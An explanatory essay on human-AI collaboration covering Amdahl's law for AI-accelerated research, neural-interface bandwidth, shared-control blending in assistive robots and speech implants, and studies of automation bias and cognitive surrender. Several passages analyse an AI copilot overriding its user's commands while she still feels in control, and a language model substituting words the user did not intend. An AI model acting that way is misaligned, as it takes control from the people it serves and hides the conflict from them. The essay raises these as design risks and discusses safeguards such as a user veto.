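| AI's speed on its part | Speed-up of the whole job | Human share of the time that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% |
| Infinite | 5 times | 100% |

Making the AI a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster adds little, because the person already accounts for most of the time. Running several agents at once doesn't remove this limit, because a person who must spend 12 minutes on each job can finish at most five an hour. An employer who wants to go faster has to hire more people, shorten the human steps or remove them, and removing them looks more attractive as the AI improves.

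One critic of cyborgism, applying this law, would have been surprised if the method sped up research by even 50%, which assumes that human steps take at least about two-thirds of the time. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for a method in which a person reads and chooses every paragraph.

By the same reasoning, a faster interface helps most when communicating a decision takes longer than making it. Suppose a person thinks for 10 seconds and then takes 2 seconds to pass her decision to the machine. A neural interface that communicates a hundred times faster cuts the 2 seconds to 0.02, but it shortens the whole cycle by only about a sixth, from 12 seconds to 10.02. If she instead thinks for 2 seconds and takes 10 to communicate, the same interface cuts the cycle from 12 seconds to 2.1, making it nearly six times as fast. Someone who can't speak or type is in the second situation, so an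 implant can transform his life, but most healthy people who direct an AI are closer to the first.

Amdahl's law assumes that the human share of the work stays fixed, but in practice people rearrange their work. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make the same work go about 1.2 times as fast. They put most of the saved time into more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output, so part of the saving had led to new work for humans. These are the scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who collected them work for Google, which sells AI.

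### How fast people can send information

The bandwidth argument for merging assumes that a faster channel would let the brain send out much more information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, questioned this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion.

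Zheng and Meister reached the figure by counting how many distinguishable choices a person makes in a given time. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They collected estimates for other activities, from video games to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and most were within a few times that rate. They concluded that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes it had, and that he might as well use a telephone. By the same method, the man who averaged 56 words a minute with his speech decoder sent a little under 5 bits a second, so he has room to improve, but perhaps not very much.

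The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works faster than this. In their view, the estimate mostly counts deliberate choices and leaves out the enormous amount of information the nervous system uses, much of it unconsciously, to control movement. They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but it is less clear whether this additional information helps a person direct an AI, because the signals that keep her balanced carry little information about what she wants.

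Musk's bouquet example suggests a different objection, that people picture far more than they can express. Zheng and Meister think people overestimate how much detail they are aware of at any moment. Even if they are right, a limit on deliberate choices leaves open the possibility that recordings might pick up reactions a person never deliberately sends. Long hoped to use these reactions to train AI.

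A person can also steer a great deal through a slow channel if the machine generates the options. Ten bits are enough to choose one option out of 1,024. Someone using Loom who picks one of five continuations supplies only about 2.3 bits, yet the choice can change everything that follows. The hard part is reading five paragraphs and working out which is best, and a faster brain-computer link wouldn't help with that.

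### AI research in 2026

AI companies have a good deal of evidence about where people still matter, because they use their own models to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate of success without help was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

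OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The change is still fast, and Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose all research consisted of equally long tasks of two to four hours, and agents did their 46% instantly but gave no help with the rest. Research would go about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times at the March rate. Agents do help with the rest, though. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI had earlier found at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents might not have finished those tasks alone.

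Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious. It reports that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly, and that people remain involved even as AI takes over some parts of it. This would be expected if people had become the bottleneck, but they may also be involved partly because company policy requires it.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, rather than AI that improves itself without people. His remark is compatible with the October finding if AI speeds up many steps but the overall process still has to wait for people. It could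 also be explained by that wait having become shorter since October.

People's contribution is also changing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the progress of its model Claude to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, a more experienced one works out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, much of which employees at the first two levels would once have written. eWeek reports that high-level planning made up only a small part of what agents did at OpenAI. That may be because agents are worse at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

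These companies are measuring who does the work, which doesn't establish whether a person improves it. A lab could test this by giving the same research problems to agents alone, researchers alone and mixed teams, and having outsiders grade the results without knowing who produced them. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers already value the agents more than they value many of their colleagues.

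## Who controls the action when a person and an AI act together

Even when a person clearly improves the result, it can be hard to say how much of a joint action was hers. Engineers who build robot arms for disabled people have an unusually exact way to describe this. In shared control, a program combines the person's command and the AI's command into one action, often by the rule

action = (1 − α) × human command + α × AI command.

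The number α (alpha) is the AI's share of control. At 0 the person controls the device alone, and at 1 the AI does. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) write in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* that many assistive robots use some form of the rule. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the rule to robot training. When a person steps in to correct a robot, the program blends the correction with what the robot was about to do, and the robot learns from the blend.

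Suppose a woman uses a neural interface to move a cursor along a line. She pushes left, a command of −1, but the AI has inferred that she wants a target on the right, so its command is +1. If the AI's weight, α, is 0.3, the result is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4, and the cursor moves left at 40% of the speed she asked for. If α is 0.5, the commands cancel and the cursor stays still. If α is 0.7, the result is +0.4, and the cursor moves right even though she is still pushing left as hard as before.

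The changeover needn't come at 0.5. If she pushes with strength h and the AI pushes the other way with strength r, the cursor goes the AI's way whenever

α > h / (h + r).

If a user's decoder picks up only a faint signal (h = 0.25), a full-strength AI controls the direction once α exceeds 0.2. The users who need the most help, those with the weakest signals, are therefore also the easiest to overrule.

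Some designers cap the AI's share. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits α to 0.8 so that the user always keeps some control. At that cap, the cursor in the example would still move right, at +0.6, and she would have to push more than four times as hard as the AI to reverse it. Guaranteeing the user a share of the command therefore gives her only a fairly weak guarantee about the outcome. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes a stricter alternative, in which the machine replaces a command only if it calculates that the command would lead to an unsafe state. This leaves the person's commands unchanged most of the time, but somebody has to define "unsafe" beforehand.

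A designer can also divide the action into parts. In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, the robot arm moved only while the user pushed a joystick, and α affected only the direction. Even at α = 1, the user could stop the arm by letting go of the joystick.

### How the AI guesses the goal

The AI can't help until it has some idea of what the person wants. Typically it has a list of possible goals, and it compares her movements so far with those of someone heading for each one. Bayes' rule then gives

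P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on a table and both seem equally likely at first. If her first movement is three times as likely from someone reaching for the blue cup, the AI puts the chance of blue at 75%. A second movement of the same kind raises it to 90%. Many systems increase α as this confidence grows, so the AI takes over more of the movement.

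The AI's help has already moved the arm towards the blue cup, so if the program treats the arm's position as evidence of her intention, it is partly confirming its own guess. The program should count only what she contributed as evidence.

The list of goals may also be incomplete. Suppose she wants a spoon that isn't on it, and her movements would have a probability of only 2% if she wanted the blue cup and 0.2% if she wanted the red one. Bayes' rule compares only the listed goals, so blue still gets a probability of about 91%. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes that the robot estimate how well its best guess explains the person's input, and give the person more authority when the fit is poor. This should help with the spoon, but it won't help if her movements fit the blue cup well and she wanted something just behind it.

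### The UCLA copilot study

In a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined an AI "copilot" with a neural interface that needs no surgery. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded brain activity through the scalp. A decoder turned the recordings into movements, while a second AI system with a camera inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it.

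In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants did both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and couldn't complete the task without it. His cursor control was almost four times as good with the copilot, according to the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández's comments on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

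Fernández said the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". Task times and completion counts can't establish that, because the experimenters chose the targets, and a copilot that overrode its user would also score well if it guessed those targets correctly. A harder test would let people choose their own targets in secret and change their minds halfway, then count how often the arm followed their choices. Fernández also noted that the study had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

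Still, shared control should sometimes be compared with a caregiver's help rather than with unaided control. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee says such a device could let people do everyday tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. A caregiver who fetches a glass of water makes the whole movement, so a patient who controls even a modest part of the device's movement may have more control than before.

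### Feeling in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one controls an action and its effects. Collier and colleagues studied it by having 24 people guide a robot arm to objects with α set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. The correlation between agency scores and path length was 0.52. The researchers had given the robot the correct goal in advance, so people felt less in control even without the AI guessing their goal wrongly.

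The participants then got a dial to set α themselves. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in about 54% of the 192 trials, close to 1 in 20% of them, and at 0 in fewer than 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials nobody moved it during the task. Participants may have liked an even split, or they may have been too busy with the arm to adjust the dial. If they were too busy, whoever chooses the default largely decides how much control users have.

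These volunteers were mostly young, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users. They cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full automation took significantly less effort but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

A computer may be able to give a person a little help without reducing their sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment in which a computer helped people steer a mouse to a target, and a tone followed their click. People tend to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect, and researchers use this as an indirect sign of agency. The underestimation persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high help.

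People can also be wrong about whether they are in control. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues had 15 healthy people move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand. After each trial, the participants said whether they had felt in control. They said yes 84% of the time when the cursor followed their decoded brain signals without added delay, and between 20% and 34% of the time, depending on the delay, when the researchers secretly reversed the cursor's direction.

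In some trials the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signals. People still said they felt in control in 39% of these trials, with large differences between individuals. Their answers depended on how often the cursor happened to go the way they had been told to move it. When it did so about 65% of the time, they were equally likely to feel in control or not. How consistently they produced the right brain signals made almost no difference to their answers.

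If a copilot ignored its user but guessed her wishes well, she would probably still feel in control. She can feel that way even when it guesses wrong, if the result looks acceptable, because she judges mainly by the result. She'll notice a cursor heading for the wrong side of the screen, but she is less likely to notice a choice she might have made herself, especially if she hadn't quite decided. This goes somewhat beyond what Evans and colleagues tested, since their participants always had a definite target.

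False success may also affect learning. *Mine Works Better*, a study of neural interfaces in virtual reality, cites research in which overly positive feedback improved the performance of people who had been doing badly but worsened that of people who had been doing well. A copilot that hides its user's misses may remove information she needs to improve.

### The piano that seemed to play itself

Nancy Smith had something like the opposite experience. A car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down, and years later she joined a clinical trial led by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen at the California Institute of Technology. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes how she imagined playing a keyboard on a screen while her implant turned her brain signals into simple melodies such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". She got the music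 she was imagining, but she said the keys seemed to "hit themselves without me thinking about it".

According to Andersen, the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried. Besides the usual implant in the motor cortex, she had one in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. A decoder can read the goal of a movement from signals there within a couple of hundred milliseconds, according to Scientific American's *Machines That Translate Wants into Actions*. Working out the path of a movement from the motor cortex can take more than a second.

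Brain activity precedes the felt intention to act in people generally, not only those with implants. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* cites recordings in which neurons in frontal areas became active up to about 1.5 seconds before people felt the intention to act. Ordinarily a person's muscles also take time to respond, so she feels the intention before she sees her hand move. An implant bypasses the muscles, so a note may sound before she feels the intention.

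On this reading, the tune was Nancy Smith's and the machine only removed a delay. But researchers disagree about what the early activity means. If some of it is preparation that Smith could still abandon, a decoder that acts on it carries out a decision she hasn't finished making, and under either interpretation she can't stop a note that has already played.

Her case and the random cursor together suggest that users' reports are poor evidence of who controls an action. A better test is whether the action changes when the person's intention does. The reports still matter, because people may abandon a device that makes them feel they aren't in control.

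### Language models in speech implants

In a speech implant, a language model does much of what the copilot does for a cursor. The program weighs how well the recorded signals fit each string of words against how likely those words are in ordinary English. In outline, it picks the words with the highest value of

log P(signals | words) + λ × log P(words).

The weight λ (lambda) plays a similar role to α. In an invented example, a man tries to say "Please call Nell". His signals fit "Nell" three times as well as "now", but the language model gives "now" ten times the probability of "Nell" after "please call". If λ is 1, the system chooses "now", because the language model's factor of 10 outweighs the signals' factor of 3. If λ is 0.4, the factor of 10 shrinks to about 2.5, and the system chooses "Nell".

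When two commands conflict, a cursor can slow down or stop, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong. A spoken sentence has to use either "Nell" or "now", so the listener hears a fluent request that the man might well have made, with no sign of the conflict.

Language models usually make these devices much more accurate. With one, the man with ALS studied by Card and colleagues got more than 96% of words right in tests with set sentences. Accuracy is much lower for inner speech, in which a person imagines speaking without trying to move their mouth. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues decoded imagined sentences from three people in real time (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). The error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and ranged from 26% to 54% for the two people who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary.

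Kunz and colleagues also found a way to keep the language model from supplying the answer. Two participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen. An ordinary language model might produce "four, five, six" because those words often appear in that order, so the researchers used one whose vocabulary was limited to numbers and which predicted each number without regard to the one before. The decoded numbers still tended to rise as the counting went on, which is good evidence that they came from the participants' brains.

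When participants thought freely about things such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish the phrases because they couldn't tell whether the output reflected what participants were thinking. That seems wise, since a good language model can produce a plausible phrase from very little information.

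Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. Futurism reports that he used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to draft his replies on the social network X. Grok contributes far more than the language model in a speech implant because it proposes things he might want to say. According to Scientific American, this helps him converse at a typical speed.

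Little of such a reply may come from the user. As a rough calculation, a 30-word reply contains about 150 bits of information by Zheng and Meister's estimate, and choosing one of four drafts supplies 2. The user supplies more by typing a few words of instruction or editing the draft, but the tone, reasons and jokes would still come largely from Grok.

Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, predicts that long-term use of a chatbot that mediates all of someone's communication will influence how that person thinks, because people absorb what they express into their identity. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes AI as a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He asks whether people who give up some control will feel that an action isn't theirs, or come to feel that it was what they wanted all along. Experiments by Evans and colleagues make the second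 outcome quite believable when a draft is well written.

### Giving the user a veto

The simplest safeguard is for the system to ask before acting. In a video from Neuralink's speech trial, participant Kenneth Shock told his partner "I love you" in a synthetic version of his former voice. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that he started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it.

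Confirming a whole sentence adds little time. At 56 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes nearly 11 seconds, so a 1.5-second confirmation adds about 14%. But a user can't confirm each movement of a cursor that updates many times a second, and can only correct a movement after it has begun.

A speech implant also shouldn't broadcast what its user is only thinking. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions, which would give implants there some natural protection. But Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech appears in parts of the motor cortex as a weaker version of the signal for attempted speech, and that even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up some of it. They tried two safeguards to prevent this.

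For devices that decode attempted speech, researchers trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This works partly because brain activity contains a signal that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. The decoder then ignored inner speech without getting worse at decoding attempted speech, though the researchers had tested this only on recordings.

For devices that decode inner speech itself, they kept the system locked until the user imagined saying a keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system correctly detected whether she had used the keyword in 98.75% of trials (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%), which corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials.

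That result is promising, but the test was small, so the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 7%. The figure also combines failures to unlock, which are a nuisance, with accidental unlocking, which could expose a private thought. If 1% of stretches of ordinary inner speech opened the lock, someone who had 500 stretches in a day could expect about five accidental openings. The password also controls only when the system listens. The language model can still produce the wrong words after the system is unlocked, so a user would want to confirm the sentence as well.

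Signals from the user's brain may provide a way to veto mistaken actions. Synchron, which inserts its interface through a blood vessel, says in unpublished work that it can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a paralysed man whose implant moved his own hand by stimulating the muscles. His motor-cortex signals reflected whether the feedback matched the movement he intended, and they varied with how much control he felt.

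Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, points out that correcting such mistakes automatically would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf. It seems safer to use the signal to pause and ask the user. A false alarm then delays her only briefly, whereas an automatic correction might replace a choice she meant. Developers can also use error signals to retrain the decoder. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a six-hour experiment with ten people in which such retraining improved accuracy by about 20%.

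### Two controllers and a delay

Corrections can cause trouble if they arrive late. In October 1977, NASA's test space shuttle *Enterprise* began to pitch and roll as its pilot tried to land. The flight controls responded with a delay, so by the time the craft reacted to one correction, he had already pushed further. He then had to push back the other way, and the craft was late to respond to that too. The shuttle bounced on the runway and steadied after he eased off the controls.

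Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation, but many prefer "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the older name seems to imply that the pilot is at fault. The oscillation can arise from the interaction between a good pilot and a sound control system.

A small model shows how the same thing could happen with a person and an AI. Both want to bring a cursor to a target, and each acts on where the cursor was one step ago. If together they correct a fraction k of the error they saw, then

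next error = current error − k × previous error.

In this model, the swings die away if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose the person and the AI each correct 60% of the error when working alone. If both apply their full correction, k is 1.2. The table starts with an error of 1, and a minus sign means the cursor has passed the target.

| Step | Error with either one alone (k = 0.6) | Error with both at once (k = 1.2) |
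|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 5 | −0.06 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 0.09 | −2.55 |
| 11 | −0.06 | 3.33 |

The blending rule avoids the simplest version of this problem because it averages the two commands instead of adding them. With α at 0.5, each contributes 0.3 to k, which stays at 0.6. But a user who finds that the cursor does only half of what she asks may learn to push twice as hard. This raises k to 0.9, and the swings still die away, but slowly. If the AI also doubles its commands, k returns to 1.2.

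Longer delays lower the limit for k. If the user and the AI both act on information that is two steps old, the limit falls from 1 to about 0.62, and even the user who adapts alone will make the cursor swing. She may not know why, since the participants studied by Evans and colleagues felt no less in control when the researchers added delays of up to a second.

An AI could ease off, as the shuttle pilot did, when it detects a series of rapid reversals. Lowering α whenever the AI loses confidence is less reliable, because the share of control can then swing back and forth too. When the user struggles with the cursor, the AI's confidence drops and it withdraws. When she then heads smoothly for the target, its confidence rises and it takes over again. Designers can limit this by making α change gradually, but then an AI that has guessed the wrong target also keeps control for longer.

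## Whether people can catch the errors of an AI they think with

People disagree about whether working closely with an AI makes its errors easier or harder to catch. A translator who reads each suggestion as it appears can correct a misreading before it affects the next chapter. Solé and colleagues expect close links to help for this reason, as long as the person keeps control, and Gutoreva and colleagues want the person and the AI to regulate each other. But after a few months the translator may have picked up the AI's way of interpreting the author, so its misreadings will look right to her. Those who favour separation think she needs some distance from the AI to notice its errors.

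A simple loop, which is only an illustration, shows how both could happen. Suppose an error passes back and forth between a person and an AI. In each round the AI returns some share of the error, which can be more than 100% if it exaggerates, and the person adopts some share of what comes back. Call the product of the two shares g. Then

next error = g × current error.

If the person adopts 80% of what the AI returns, g is 0.8 when the AI returns the whole error and 1.2 when it returns 150% of the error.

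| Rounds | Error at g = 0.8 | Error at g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |

With a closer link, a person and an AI go through more rounds in a day, so the error disappears sooner if g is below 1 and grows faster if g is above 1. A closer link could also change g. Someone who works with an AI all day might learn where it fails, or might stop checking it.

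### Bias that grows between people and AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 people to test whether small biases grow through feedback between people and AI. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

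A new group of 50 people did the same task alongside the network. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Over 300 sets, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from about 51% to 61%. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

The network increased the original bias about fivefold, from 3 percentage points above an even split to 15, and by the end people had adopted about three-quarters of that larger bias, so g is about 3.7. But the experiment went round the loop only once, with different people at the start and end. Nobody trained a second network on the new answers to see whether the bias would keep growing, though it would have to level off somewhere below 100%.

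The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad, because always answering "sad" matches 53% of such answers and no other strategy does better. An AI that learns from inconsistent human judgements may therefore turn a slight leaning into a strong one because this makes its predictions more accurate.

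The bias didn't grow when Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants. People changed their answer in 33% of cases when the network disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. Both the answers people saw and their belief about the source had an effect. People drifted to about 55% when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a human, and also when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

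In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. One program overestimated by 25 points on average. People's own estimates shifted by about 2 points after 30 trials with it, and by 5 points in a longer follow-up in which 50 people worked only with that program. They adopted 8% to 20% of its bias, far less than in the experiment with faces, so g varies greatly between tasks. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants later said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Underestimating the biased program's influence makes it harder for people to correct for it.

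Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who in a line-up was probably a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

### Cognitive surrender

When a chatbot explains a wrong answer, the explanation might help people spot the error or might make the answer more convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles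 and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot used it on about half of the puzzles. When they used it, they followed its advice 93% of the time if the advice was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

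Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. Automation bias, the older term, is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, and it is still large.

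In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. But they improved people's unaided performance even more. A wrong chatbot cost people about 12 percentage points without the incentives and about 19 with them, so people who were trying hard still lost a good deal by having bad advice available. (The figures without the chatbot come from only one puzzle per person, so the difference between 12 and 19 may not mean much.)

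An AI can also make people answer when they would otherwise admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, its advice cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When wrong answers lost them money, people asked the AI less often but still declined far less than people without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as it does in many search engines and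 writing tools.

Marcoccia and colleagues' results show that people lose a useful safeguard, the awareness that they don't know an answer, which might lead them to look it up. Because the researchers picked questions that the AI would fail, the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

Some evidence suggests that people who consult an AI more often catch fewer of its errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false information in a chatbot and recorded how 77 people used it in three tasks. People who accepted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the chatbot's response, while those who accepted many kept going back to its responses throughout. This correlation may not be causal, since people who understood the task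 less well may have both consulted the chatbot more and missed more errors. Interviews with software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) suggest that reliance can also reinforce itself, because students who had stopped evaluating the AI's code asked it for even more help when they got stuck.

### Feedback from outside the pair

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI is by talking to it. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could change the participant's mind in the fifth.

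When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they went along with the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the chatbot that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues don't treat as real. Conversation alone didn't teach people which chatbot to trust. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In a version with human advisers, people relied on the chatbot more than on the humans (83% against 65%), which fits the effect of the AI label that Glickman and Sharot found.

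The loop can include outside feedback of this kind. Suppose that in each round something independent of the person and the AI removes a share c of the error. Then g becomes g × (1 − c), and an error growing at g = 1.2 starts to shrink once c exceeds about 17%. So even a fairly weak outside check could be enough if it came every round. A programmer often has one because she can run the code, and a translator can look at the Portuguese text. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her colleagues respect her may have no such check.

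This is a problem for the idea that a person and an AI can stay accurate by regulating each other. These experiments suggest that they also need outside feedback to correct them, and they may stay accurate where they get it often.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warnings are the simplest remedy, but they seem to do little. The title of a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gives its result. Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given advice with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than those given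 sound advice.

A display of uncertainty worked better in a follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which helped.

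The score and colour came from three language models from different families, so the doctors got a second opinion from outside their conversation with ChatGPT. This signal will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and the correlated errors in the study by Shi and colleagues suggest that this is a real risk. Other models may also miss naturally occurring mistakes more often than mistakes that researchers plant.

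An AI's explanations only sometimes help people catch its errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A designer could make checking easier, for example by putting the original sentence next to each suggested translation.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The order seems to matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even experienced clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Psychologists call a forced first answer a "cognitive forcing function", a term that also covers imposed pauses and required counter-arguments. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations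 do, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective measures the most frustrating. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to leave these measures out.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer may also protect them on a single question but not over many. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered first, yet their first answers still drifted towards the network's.

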